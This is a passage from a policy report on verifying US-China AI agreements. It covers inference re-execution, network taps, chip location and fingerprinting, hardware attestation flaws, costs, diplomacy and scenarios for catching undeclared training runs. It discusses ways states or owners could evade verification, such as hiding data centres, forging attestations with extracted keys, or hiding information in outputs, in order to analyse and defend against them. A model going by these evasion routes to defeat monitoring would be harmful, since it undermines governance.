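Repeating the declared work is difficult because the same computation does not always give exactly the same result. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). According to *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying inference, the order of the additions often depends on how many requests a server is handling at once, which changes constantly.

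Owners can prevent this by fixing the order. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that makes honest repetitions identical to the last bit, so a verifier can compare two outputs directly. But *LLM-42* (2026) explains that fixing the order reduces how much work chips can do in parallel and requires engineers to write and maintain new low-level software.

An exact match also requires the same kind of chip and the same software. According to *DiFR*, verifiers will probably need statistical tests where these differ, as they would if China used Huawei's chips to repeat American computations. Such tests have to accept small differences, which a cheat might use to hide information in the outputs. All three papers deal with inference, whereas checking a training run would mean reproducing work that thousands of chips did together.

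Two companies are building larger tests. Amodo, an engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is working on a pilot that combines network taps with the *DiFR* method on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers so that a government-funded team can try to defeat various verification methods. That team has the final say over the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Amodo's account gives no results from either project.

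### Network taps and the secrets they might reveal

Most work on network taps is still at the design stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world. It would record hashes of the traffic, and a secure cluster would later check these against the data. A tap on these links would make it harder to smuggle out a model trained in secret, though it could not detect the training run directly. People could still hide information in the questions they send to a model, since these can contain almost anything. More taps inside the data centre could record data that the chips exchange while they compute.

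About 40 people met in Berkeley for a workshop on such devices and mostly agreed on a first version to build, according to nacicankaya, a participant, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. It would combine devices that fit into existing data centres with a secure cluster whose outgoing connections are restricted. They thought small demonstrations could use off-the-shelf parts. But nacicankaya describes the community working on treaty verification in mainland China as "essentially nonexistent", and an agreement would need Chinese experts who could examine the equipment and trust it.

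Inspectors' instruments might also reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which attackers used physical signals such as magnetic fields to reconstruct a model's structure and weights. Their own classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings per second. A slower sensor might therefore be enough for inspectors, but they did not test whether it would reveal less.

Daley mentions a study that measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks, but cautions that this does not show that a whole monitoring system could protect secrets from a hostile state.

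### Measuring where a chip is

Location checks have come closer to practical use than most other on-chip functions. In the delay test described earlier, which ruled out nine of 11 false locations, only 30 landmarks provided measurements. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* also reports two tests with RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices around the world. Many more landmarks, some of them much closer to the chip, gave better results:

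| Rented machine | Landmarks used | Radius of the smallest circle | False locations ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | 9 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | 11 of 11 |
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | 11 of 11 |

The measurements placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed site and the V100 within 270 km. The B200 result excludes a 169th landmark because its reported time was physically impossible. That landmark's registered location was probably wrong. A verifier would need to control its landmarks or at least know exactly where they are.

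This accuracy is enough to show that a chip is in the right country if the country is large or the chip is far from a border. But a move to a secret building in the next city could go undetected. The machines' owners were also not trying to deceive the researchers, for instance by answering with a stolen key.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to identify chips without a stored key. Their program makes the parts of a chip race to update a shared counter. The order in which they succeed depends partly on tiny manufacturing differences, so it can serve as a fingerprint. In a test of 24 H200s, a single fingerprint identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two fingerprints identified it every time.

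Verifying an agreement would require telling millions of chips apart. Tee and Happel have not yet shown whether the fingerprints stay the same after a chip is moved or restarted, or when its temperature changes. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* also reports perfect separation, using a different type of fingerprint, but it compared only two chips, which were different products.

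Another problem is that each of Tee and Happel's fingerprints takes about 2.9 seconds to compute, while a location check depends on differences of a few milliseconds. An owner who found a way to compute the fingerprint 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip as much as 2,900 km away without answering late.

### Failures of security built into chips

The worry about stolen keys is justified. According to a 2025 NVIDIA document cited by Tee and Happel, the company's confidential computing is not meant to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, and the owner of a data centre always has that access.

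In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix carried out such an attack using physical access to a server and equipment that cost less than $1,000. They extracted the keys that recent Intel processors use for attestation, and could then produce false reports that passed the normal checks. They also recovered secret keys from software that recent AMD processors were supposed to protect. NVIDIA's AI chips were affected too, because their confidential computing relies on the processor beside them. Intel and AMD replied that they do not design these products to resist physical attacks.

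That answer may satisfy a company that rents servers from a reputable cloud provider, but it would not satisfy a rival state. The result supports Baker and colleagues' doubts about the security functions in today's chips. The researchers did not test the tamper-responding enclosures that FlexHEG would use, so the result does not rule them out.

NVIDIA had already tried and failed to restrict its own chips. In February 2021 it released the RTX 3060, a graphics card that was supposed to detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and run it at half speed. The restriction relied on the chip, its firmware and the driver software working together. Within weeks, NVIDIA accidentally published a test version of the driver that removed the limit. In 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full mining speed on many later cards with similar limits.

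The mining limit was a commercial measure, and NVIDIA had less reason to protect it than two governments would have to protect a treaty. But like a limit on AI training, it had to recognise one kind of work without restricting other work. It also failed partly because of NVIDIA's mistake, so both sides of an agreement would need to check every firmware update, including those that seem unrelated to verification.

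A weakness in the underlying mathematics could affect many chips at once. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers, but they did not name the affected algorithms, so the public cannot tell whether the findings concern the signatures that AI chips use.

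If a signing method that AI chips use failed, an attacker might be able to forge attestations or approve false firmware without opening the chips. Manufacturers could replace some signing methods with an update, but the first check in secure boot is often built permanently into the chip to prevent tampering. If that check relied only on the failed method, the chip might be impossible to repair. Inspectors would then have to treat it like an older chip and rely on seals, counts and external instruments. Designers could reduce this risk by giving new chips two signing methods based on different mathematics and requiring both signatures.

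### First uses in export controls

Governments first took a practical interest in these functions because of export controls, where physical checks have been open to simple fraud. Avellar describes how the defendants in the Supermicro smuggling case allegedly deceived inspectors by setting up non-working copies of servers that had already gone to China and putting the right labels and serial-number stickers on them. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar recommends that inspectors confirm that the equipment works and, for a stronger check, have a running chip prove its identity with its secret key.

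NVIDIA is developing software that estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to communicate with NVIDIA's servers. The software follows a rudimentary prototype for the H100 and will reportedly appear first on the newer Blackwell chips. In December 2025 NVIDIA described it as optional for customers. It would help an honest owner show that its chips had stayed in place, but a smuggler could choose not to install it.

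The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks on exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The bill does not prescribe a method, but delay checks would qualify. Their cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Avellar cites estimates of less than $1 million for firmware development and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers.

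In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20, its chip for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American politicians for tracking functions in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely, and the regulator published no technical evidence that they did.

The suspicion caused a dispute even though the tracking requirement was only a proposal. China had no part in designing the proposed functions and would have had no control over the servers or keys they relied on. Under an agreement between rivals, both governments could examine the design and apply the same checks to American and Chinese chips. Chinese officials might still reject a location function in an American chip, because a list of where China's chips are would be valuable to the US armed forces no matter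 who designed the function.

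## How experts and governments rate the three routes

Nobody has tested a complete verification system, so any comparison of the three routes depends heavily on expert judgement. Four broad assessments published in 2024 and 2025 mostly agree on which methods states could use immediately and which need years of research. They differ on how much intelligence agencies can find out, whether insiders would talk, and how much access a government would grant.

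### How the researchers reached their ratings

Wasil and colleagues rate intelligence gathering as a valuable starting point, inspections as more robust, and on-chip mechanisms as a promising long-term goal. They reviewed earlier work on AI verification and on agreements in fields such as nuclear security, and talked informally to experts, but do not claim to have covered the field systematically. For each of their ten methods, they looked for a precedent and a way to evade it. They wanted reliable methods that would give warning before a cheat gained a real advantage.

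Some of their precedents are weak. Their closest precedent for a chip that reports forbidden work is NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining, which outside software had defeated on many graphics cards by 2022. For whistleblowers, they cite an American programme that awarded $83 million to three people who revealed that the investment firm Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. American law protected those people, but a government running a secret AI project would try to punish anyone who reported it.

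Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also drew on the literature and discussions with experts, and added rough estimates of feasibility and lead times. They assume that governments strongly want an agreement and that a well-resourced state may try to cheat. Inspectors could start work immediately, and a retrofitted version of FlexHEG, the programmable guarantee system, could probably be ready in less than two years. Most other methods would need years of research.

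That estimate dates from November 2024, so the two years have now passed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wrote in late 2026 that most promising verification technologies still had no working prototype. Lead times like these are therefore estimates of how long the work would take once someone funds it, not of when it will be ready.

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and did their own analysis. They looked for "layers", sets of methods that could each verify an agreement without the others, and described six: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They outlined a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that states could get round the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress.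 The layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation.

Harack and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, wanted conclusions that would hold in bad conditions, so they made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread training over many sites with almost no loss of efficiency.
- Algorithms may improve rapidly.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
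- A treaty may have to cover even that secret work.

Under these assumptions, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then.

Their assumption about distributed training is more pessimistic for a verifier than Rahman's model, in which a dispersed run of 10^26 FLOP wasted about four-fifths of its computing. A verifier enforcing that limit would therefore face a somewhat easier problem than the one they considered. But their forecast depends on engineers building verification hardware that a hostile state cannot defeat, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

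The agreement among the four assessments is weaker evidence than it looks, because the field is small. Even by an optimistic measure, IFP counts barely 50 people working on technical AI verification worldwide. Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage each co-wrote two of the four assessments, and Wasil and colleagues credit Baker with two of their suggestions.

### The three routes side by side

The next table groups the ratings by route. Entries marked "inference" combine evidence from earlier sections and are not any researcher's own rating.

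| | Intelligence means | On-site inspections | On-chip mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Readiness** | Wasil and colleagues: states already have long experience with these methods | Scher and Thiergart: chip counts and cameras could start now. Baker and colleagues: taps and sensors need more research | Wasil and colleagues: a long-term goal |
| **Access needed** | Wasil and colleagues: little or none | Wasil and colleagues: approval from the suspected state | Wasil and colleagues: agreement from the countries that make advanced chips. Shavit: inspectors must also examine some chips in person |
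| **Staff and money** | Inference: at least $144 million to photograph China once; agencies' own costs are secret | Inference: about 155 inspectors to sample chips under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, if the world has 200 million H100-equivalents | Avellar: $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for location-check servers. Inference: the cost of a full system is unknown |
| **Information exposed** | Inference: the suspected state hands over nothing, but cannot control what a spy takes | Daley: the size of a training run could show how fast a state can mobilise its computing power | Scher and Thiergart: location checks may reveal only a general location. Inference: full records of a chip's work would reveal far more without strong privacy protection |
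| **What it detects** | Wasil and colleagues: large sites and unusual flows of electricity, hardware and money | Wasil and colleagues: chip numbers, tampering and, if chips keep activity logs, forbidden training | Baker and colleagues: potentially the clearest view of what chips are doing |
| **Main weakness** | Wasil and colleagues: violations in software, and deliberate concealment | Inference: inspectors cannot visit a building that nobody has found | Wasil and colleagues: older chips lack the functions. Baker and colleagues: the verifier may not trust the supplier |

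The methods ready now reveal the least about computation. Proving that a site's chips stayed below 10^26 FLOP requires instruments or chip functions that are still being developed.

### Where the experts disagree

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. They argue that distributed training lets many small sites act as one, that secret sites may be hard to detect, and that a narrow supply chain makes chips easier to follow. A verifier would first locate the chips through declarations, inspections and factory monitoring, and then continue to monitor them. They would also monitor data centres, but expect that to be less reliable.

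IFP is more concerned about the chips that such a system would miss. Checks on declared chips cannot reassure a government that suspects its rival of owning large undeclared data centres. IFP therefore wants American intelligence agencies to use spies, intercepted messages, satellite images and supply-chain data to find out where foreign competitors keep their chips and how they use them.

The smuggling estimates support that concern. If about 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, a census based on official sales records would miss many chips from the start. Tracking works better for future chips, but a verifier would still have to search for those that have already disappeared.

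The experts also disagree about what intelligence can achieve. Baker and colleagues treat national intelligence as a full layer of verification but satellite images only as a supplement. Spies and hackers could in principle collect evidence on all four verification tasks, which satellites cannot. However, Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of intelligence unclear and note that other countries would find its evidence hard to check.

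Harack and colleagues are more doubtful, arguing that a state cannot reliably learn the details of a rival's computing without the rival's cooperation. They think methods that need no cooperation are useful mainly for tracking a rival's activities in broad terms, such as its investment in chips and electricity. Public evidence cannot settle this disagreement.

Scher and Thiergart consider two ways of getting information from insiders, whistleblower programmes and interviews, likely to be effective and useful for checking a wide range of claims. Baker and colleagues rate both as uncertain, because the result depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. This more cautious view seems right for projects with a small, carefully chosen staff.

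Experts disagree most sharply about what states could verify today. Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many agreements, even if governments needed them very soon. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not currently verify rules on data-centre computing. The two assessments assume different amounts of access. Scher and Thiergart rely on inspectors' physical access where technology is missing, while Harack and colleagues look for methods that would protect even military secrets.

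IFP expects that an agreement reached now would probably have to rely on intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or switching off data centres. Inspectors need no new technology to confirm that chips are off, but a limit that allows most AI work to continue is much harder to verify. IFP therefore warns that a policy of slowing AI development could in practice become one of stopping it.

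Some strategists want intelligence on rival projects even if there is no agreement. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors propose that states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. A government making this threat would need to learn, without inspectors or reports from chips, where a project was and how far it had got. The strategy may also make verification harder, because a state that fears sabotage has a good reason not to declare its data centres.

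### What the routes might cost

Public evidence on costs covers parts of a verification system but not a whole one. For intelligence, it is mostly the prices of commercial satellite images. Intelligence agencies do not publish what they spend on watching foreign AI projects.

The IAEA's workload is a useful comparison for AI inspections. The agency has 280 inspectors and carries out roughly 3,000 verification activities a year, or about 11 per inspector. It covers more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, close to the top of Pilz and Heim's range for the number of data centres above 10 MW. An AI inspectorate that had to cover every data centre above 0.1 MW would face 10,000 to 30,000 sites.

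Salaries are easier to estimate. Scaled up to 200 million H100-equivalents, Shavit's method requires about 155 inspectors to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP and 1,550 for 10^25. If they earned $80,000 to $130,000, as nuclear and chemical inspectors do, the smaller group would cost $12 million to $20 million a year and the larger one $124 million to $202 million. Matching the $500,000 that a senior engineer can earn at a leading AI developer would raise the totals to about $78 million and $775 million. These estimates cover only the salaries of inspectors who examine samples of chips. Staff for interviews, factories and permanent monitoring would cost extra, as would travel and equipment.

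A full retrofit of on-chip mechanisms seems to have no public price. Petrie and Aarne estimated that companies might accept an added cost of 1 to 5% per chip, depending on whether the law required it. For 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, that would be $1.2 billion to $6 billion, compared with $120 billion to replace them. This range reflects what companies might tolerate, so the retrofit itself could cost more.

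Research costs are better documented. According to IFP, a single modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes perhaps tens of millions. IFP also cites RAND's estimate for a data centre that could run AI models while protecting them from theft by hostile states, which is $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million for a larger version. About 11,500 H100s would cost $345 million.

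A trusted cluster for re-running a rival's work would need similar protection, so the RAND figures give a rough idea of its cost. They may be too low, because verification devices can give attackers new ways into a data centre, according to IFP. Designers may therefore have to give up some security to make a site fully verifiable.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Diplomacy between the United States and China has so far produced promises to talk and to warn each other. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch at an early meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. That November, the two countries agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

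Talks resumed under President Trump. During his visit to China in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US excluded export controls on AI chips from the talks, although they are the issue China has most consistently wanted to reopen.

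Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and an incident channel at the White House a few days later. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese text refers simply to AI. Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

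In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could eventually help with verification, because an agreement that required safety tests would need tests that both sides accepted. It is unclear from public reports whether the dialogue session planned for November took place.

Later that month Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent called this one of the trip's main achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The promise would be among the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and say it would still be limited after five years of serious effort.

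Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the September arrangements include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. She compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that made accidental escalation less likely. An incident channel may serve that purpose well, but it relies on each government to report its own problems and would not expose a training run that a government wanted to hide.

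### Who would build the missing technology

Some of the pressure to prepare for stronger agreements comes from inside the AI industry. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about AI systems that increasingly do AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP considers some preparation justified, but points out that the letter gives no specific reasons for its claims and could cover many policies.

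IFP's plan centres on an AI Verification Consortium of AI companies, philanthropists and the US government, led jointly by industry and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The consortium would fund research, give engineers access to AI hardware, and build a pilot data centre to show how the parts of a verification system work together. IFP separately recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, to cover verification and its other work. It also wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to run a verification programme modelled on Project Vela, which developed ways to monitor the 1963 test ban.

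In most experiments so far, the same researchers played both inspector and cheat, so the consortium would also run a competition between teams. Each team would control a small cluster of less than 1 MW and make mock agreements with the others, for instance to answer users' questions but not train models. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated. IFP accepts that no competition can match the skill of a major intelligence service. Live trials would probably also miss methods such as blackmailing an employee or planting a backdoor in the hardware, so IFP wants expert judges to look for such weaknesses in each team's design before the competition starts.

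A more basic problem is that China might not trust equipment from a consortium led by the US government. IFP acknowledges this but thinks the work is so urgent that speed probably matters more than international support. The dispute over NVIDIA's H20 chip suggests this choice could backfire, since Chinese officials became suspicious of tracking functions that American politicians had only proposed. IFP does recommend using the new dialogue to discuss which verification technologies each country would accept and where they would use them.

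Other parts of the plan could make an agreement less attractive to both sides. IFP wants tighter export controls, which it believes could help extend the American lead in AI from about eight months to more than two years. It argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage risks and more negotiating leverage. But China would be negotiating under the controls it most wants to remove. The United States would also have less need for a deal, which would strengthen Daley's objection that a country confident of a lasting lead has little reason to accept monitoring.

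An agreement would also need help from other countries. IFP cites a White House claim that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a cloud service to train its leading model, Kimi K3, on advanced NVIDIA chips in Thailand. Inspectors with access only to sites in the US and China would have missed that training run. IFP therefore suggests that other countries' national AI institutes help develop verification methods.

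The closest thing to a shared US-Chinese position comes from researchers working outside official negotiations, in what diplomats call Track II contact. In their paper of 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues examine how the two countries could turn broad safety goals into specific, checkable claims. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and caution that some of the available mechanisms are more mature than others. They also consider how to develop verification technology that both countries trust. Joint development would probably take longer to organise than an American consortium, but it would let Chinese experts examine the equipment before its design was final.

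## How the three routes could be combined

Each route needs the others. Intelligence can identify a suspicious building, but only inspectors can confirm what is inside. Inspectors need chip records or attached instruments to learn what happened between visits, and the chip records can be trusted only while inspectors keep checking the chips for tampering.

Nuclear inspectors already depend on intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues give the example of North Korea, where the IAEA called for a special inspection after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium production.

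### Six layers and the weakest task

Baker and colleagues designed each of their six layers to cover all four verification tasks, so that several layers together would provide backups. Three layers rely on technology. The first belongs to the on-chip route and the other two to inspections:

| Task | Security features in chips | Network taps | Power meters and other sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the declared work | Signed certificates | Comparison of traffic with the declaration | Re-execution of samples |
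| Check that it meets the rules | Tests using confidential computing | Tests on separate, trusted chips | Tests on separate, trusted chips |
| Account for known data centres | Certificates for all the chips' time | Search of the traffic for other work | Comparison of power and time with the declared work |
| Rule out hidden data centres | Chips that lock if their work breaks the rules | Tracking of chips from factory to disposal | Sealed servers that lock if their work breaks the rules |

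The other three layers are interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence, which rely mainly on people. Each uses a single method for all four tasks, because an employee or a spy could reveal any kind of violation.

The backups in the bottom row of the table are weaker than they look. Locks work only on chips and servers that have them, so someone must first find the chip factories and older clusters by other means. Tracking is easiest for new chips, so if a state hid older ones before the agreement began, the verifier would have to rely mostly on people, supplemented by satellite images. The backups are therefore weakest for the task that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to fail first.

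This matters because, as a rule of thumb, a cheat will pick the task the verifier does worst. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three routes together catch 95% of undeclared runs in declared data centres but only 60% of hidden data centres. Better chip records might raise the 95% to 99%, but a cheat would build a hidden data centre and still face a 60% chance of detection. The verifier would gain more by spending the same money on informants or on tracing missing chips.

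Baker and colleagues treat the rule as an approximation, partly because the violation hardest to detect may also be expensive. A hidden data centre needs its own building, power supply and staff, which a declared one already has, so some cheats might accept a higher risk of being caught to save money. A cheat also has to know which task is weakest. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some details of the verification methods secret and publishing others so that both sides can examine them.

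A state that evades one layer of verification can also expose itself to another. If it built a data centre underwater to avoid satellites, it might have to hire one of the few companies with the necessary experience, whose staff could reveal the project. Tampering with a chip's design carries a similar risk. An expert with chip manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it needs several approvals and the company tests its chips for anomalies.

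### How much several checks add up to

The next calculation also uses invented numbers. Suppose that intelligence would catch 50% of violations of a certain type, inspections 60% and on-chip mechanisms 40%. If the three fail independently of each other, the chance that all of them miss a violation is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12

Together, the three routes would catch 88% of violations, even if each is mediocre on its own. That could bring them close to the standard for nuclear safeguards. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that the IAEA aims for about a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of a significant amount of nuclear material.

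But the checks may not be independent. A state might have compromised a company that supplies parts for both the chips and the inspectors' instruments, and also have identified the verifier's informants. If a shared failure of this kind defeats all three routes in one case in five, they catch

0.8 × 0.88 = 0.704, or about 70%

Adding a fourth check that catches 50% would raise the combined detection rate only to about 75%, and no number of extra checks with the same flaw could raise it above 80%. Removing the shared failure instead would bring it back to 88%. Verifiers should therefore care as much about how different their methods are as about how many they have.

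The percentages also have to describe the same violation. On-chip records that catch 40% of undeclared runs in declared data centres would catch almost none of those that use older chips in a secret building.

### From a satellite alert to an inspection

A search for hidden data centres will also produce false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 buildings that could be hidden data centres and that exactly one of them is. Software that examines satellite images has a 90% chance of flagging the hidden data centre and wrongly flags 2% of the other buildings:

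- Expected correct flags: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9
- Expected false flags: 999 × 0.02 = about 20
- Chance that a flagged building is the hidden data centre: 0.9 ÷ 20.9 = about 4%

A thousand candidates is not an extreme assumption. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone, with an average capacity of 75 MW, and many factories also use electricity around the clock. They recommend filtering sites by satellite first, then using other evidence.

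No government could credibly accuse a rival on a 4% chance that a flagged building is the hidden data centre, so inspectors would have to look inside. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows 20 challenge inspections per country per year, and checking all of the roughly 21 flagged buildings would use up the whole allowance. Electricity records could shorten the list. If they also had a 90% chance of flagging the hidden data centre, and wrongly flagged 10% of the other buildings, about three buildings would be flagged by both methods, each with a 29% chance of being the right one. But both methods would flag the hidden data centre only 81% of the time.

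Inspections that find nothing are useful too. If the verifier put the chance of a hidden data centre at 50%, then inspected every building the satellite software flagged without finding one, that chance would fall to about 9%. An honest state would therefore have a reason to admit the inspectors, because otherwise some 20 ordinary buildings would keep it under suspicion.

### What to introduce first

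States could begin with the methods that are ready and add others as they mature. Amodo describes this as climbing a ladder towards more robust and precise verification. Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path that starts with voluntary disclosure and moves to limits only after the two countries have tested ways to check how chips are used. Together with the evidence on readiness, these proposals suggest three stages.

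Intelligence and declarations could start immediately. Each state would list its large data centres and give notice of training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Scher and colleagues sketch a path in which the two countries would also exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems. These would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, but not its weights or algorithms. Each government would check the other's declarations against its own satellite images, trade data and informants' reports.

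This stage could provide early warning and support promises not to hide data centres from satellites, but it could not support a limit on training, because outsiders rarely learn what chips are computing. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies to begin locating rival countries' clusters before an agreement takes effect. Factory monitoring should also start as early as possible, because every untracked chip will have to be found later.

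The next stage could begin once the declarations matched what each side's intelligence agencies had found, or the declaring state had explained the differences. Both sides would also need to have examined and accepted a set of instruments. Avellar suggests that export controls could serve as a testing ground, since governments already use on-site inspections to check where exported chips are.

**Inspectors with off-chip devices** would come next, starting with chip counts, seals and cameras, and adding taps and meters as each passed its tests. This stage could support a verified shutdown or a cap on the number of chips each state owns. Baker and colleagues note that a cap on ownership requires only the search for hidden chips, because it doesn't matter what the declared ones are doing.

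Limits on training would need a wide margin, because the instruments measure chips from outside. If the best laboratory result described earlier held in practice, power readings and related checks could still miss an illegal training run at a site with 100,000 H100s, but could miss only about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP a year at a site with 10,000. Inspectors at the largest sites would therefore also need network taps or restrictions on the links between chips.

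New chips with built-in checks would follow once their designs had survived serious attacks. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot programmes first, then having world-class experts try to defeat the designs, and only then starting mass production. These chips would be needed more as algorithms improved and the compute threshold fell, because the errors of external instruments would eventually be larger than the violations they had to detect.

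On-chip records could support rules about training data and code, as well as lower limits on training. Scher and colleagues expect finer control over chips to allow more uses with fewer inspections.

The timetable is a problem. Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply that the new chips would take about four to eight years to cover the most advanced AI, so design work would have to begin during the first stage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that as computing power grows, a country has less time to respond to a rival's secret advance. In one of its examples, which gives the leading country a 12-month window, a voluntary agreement is sustainable only until about month 19. That figure depends on the assumptions, but if it is roughly right, inspectors and off-chip devices would have to sustain the agreement for years, or states would have to slow the growth of computing power. *Hardware-Level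 Governance of AI Compute* adds that the nuclear inspection system took decades to build and still has significant gaps.

### An undeclared run in a declared data centre

Suppose a state declares a site with 100,000 H100s and says the site only answers customers' questions, but secretly uses 20,000 of the chips to train a model. At the slower training rate, the run passes 10^26 FLOP after about 145 days.

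If the agreement is still in its first stage, the other state will probably not notice the training run unless an employee reports it, which could happen in the first week or never.

Inspectors with power meters have a much better chance. In the simulations described earlier, a day of readings exposed 87% of the runs that used the best disguise. If real sites behave the same way, the evidence could exist within days, but someone still has to examine it. According to Baker and colleagues, the cost of checking rises roughly in proportion to its frequency. Monthly checks would leave almost four months before the run reached the limit. But if the state used all 100,000 chips, it would reach the limit in 29 days, possibly before the first monthly check.

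An alarm alone would not prove a violation, because the example agreement allows undeclared training runs below 10^26 FLOP. The inspectors would have to determine the run's size. The 20,000 chips provide 480,000 chip-hours a day, and a run needs about 69 million chip-hours to reach that limit. The inspectors would ask for the run's records, repeat samples of the training on a trusted cluster, and check that the run did not continue an earlier one.

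The draft treaty gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain it, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In five days, the 20,000 chips would complete about 3% of an illegal run, but the whole site would complete 17%. If the explanation is unconvincing, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating from examining more samples from the site to using more intrusive tests, and then to demanding that the owner switch off the chips during the investigation. If a run used the whole site, inspectors might have to demand the shutdown almost immediately.

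On-chip certificates would make the accounting easier. After 30 days, the secret run would have used 14.4 million chip-hours, a fifth of the site's total. The owner would have to present certificates showing training or leave that time unexplained. If the state had tampered with the chips to report customer work instead, the inspectors' meters might still show a pattern typical of training. A conflict between the certificates and the meter readings would be a strong reason to examine the chips.

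The verifier must also find out who was responsible for the run, since it might belong to a customer who had rented the chips. Baker and colleagues propose requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations in their own data centres or territory. A government that failed to report one could then share the blame.

### A hidden data centre

Suppose the state moved 10,000 H100s into a converted factory before the agreement began. The site would need 17 to 20 MW, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 290 days.

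The first clue could come from the lists of chips that the states exchange. Analysts might compare the serial numbers with manufacturers' sales records and find that 10,000 chips are missing. They would then know how many chips to look for, but not where. If smugglers brought the chips into the country, the sales records may show a buyer abroad.

A site of this size probably has visible cooling equipment, so satellite analysts might flag it along with about 20 unrelated buildings. To narrow the list, they would need other sources. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that intelligence agencies first identify people and organisations likely to do forbidden research and use financial records to look for unusual hiring or chip rentals. Informants could also receive rewards. The American securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects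 and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would offer AI whistleblowers and their families asylum, which may matter more than money to someone who has informed on their own government.

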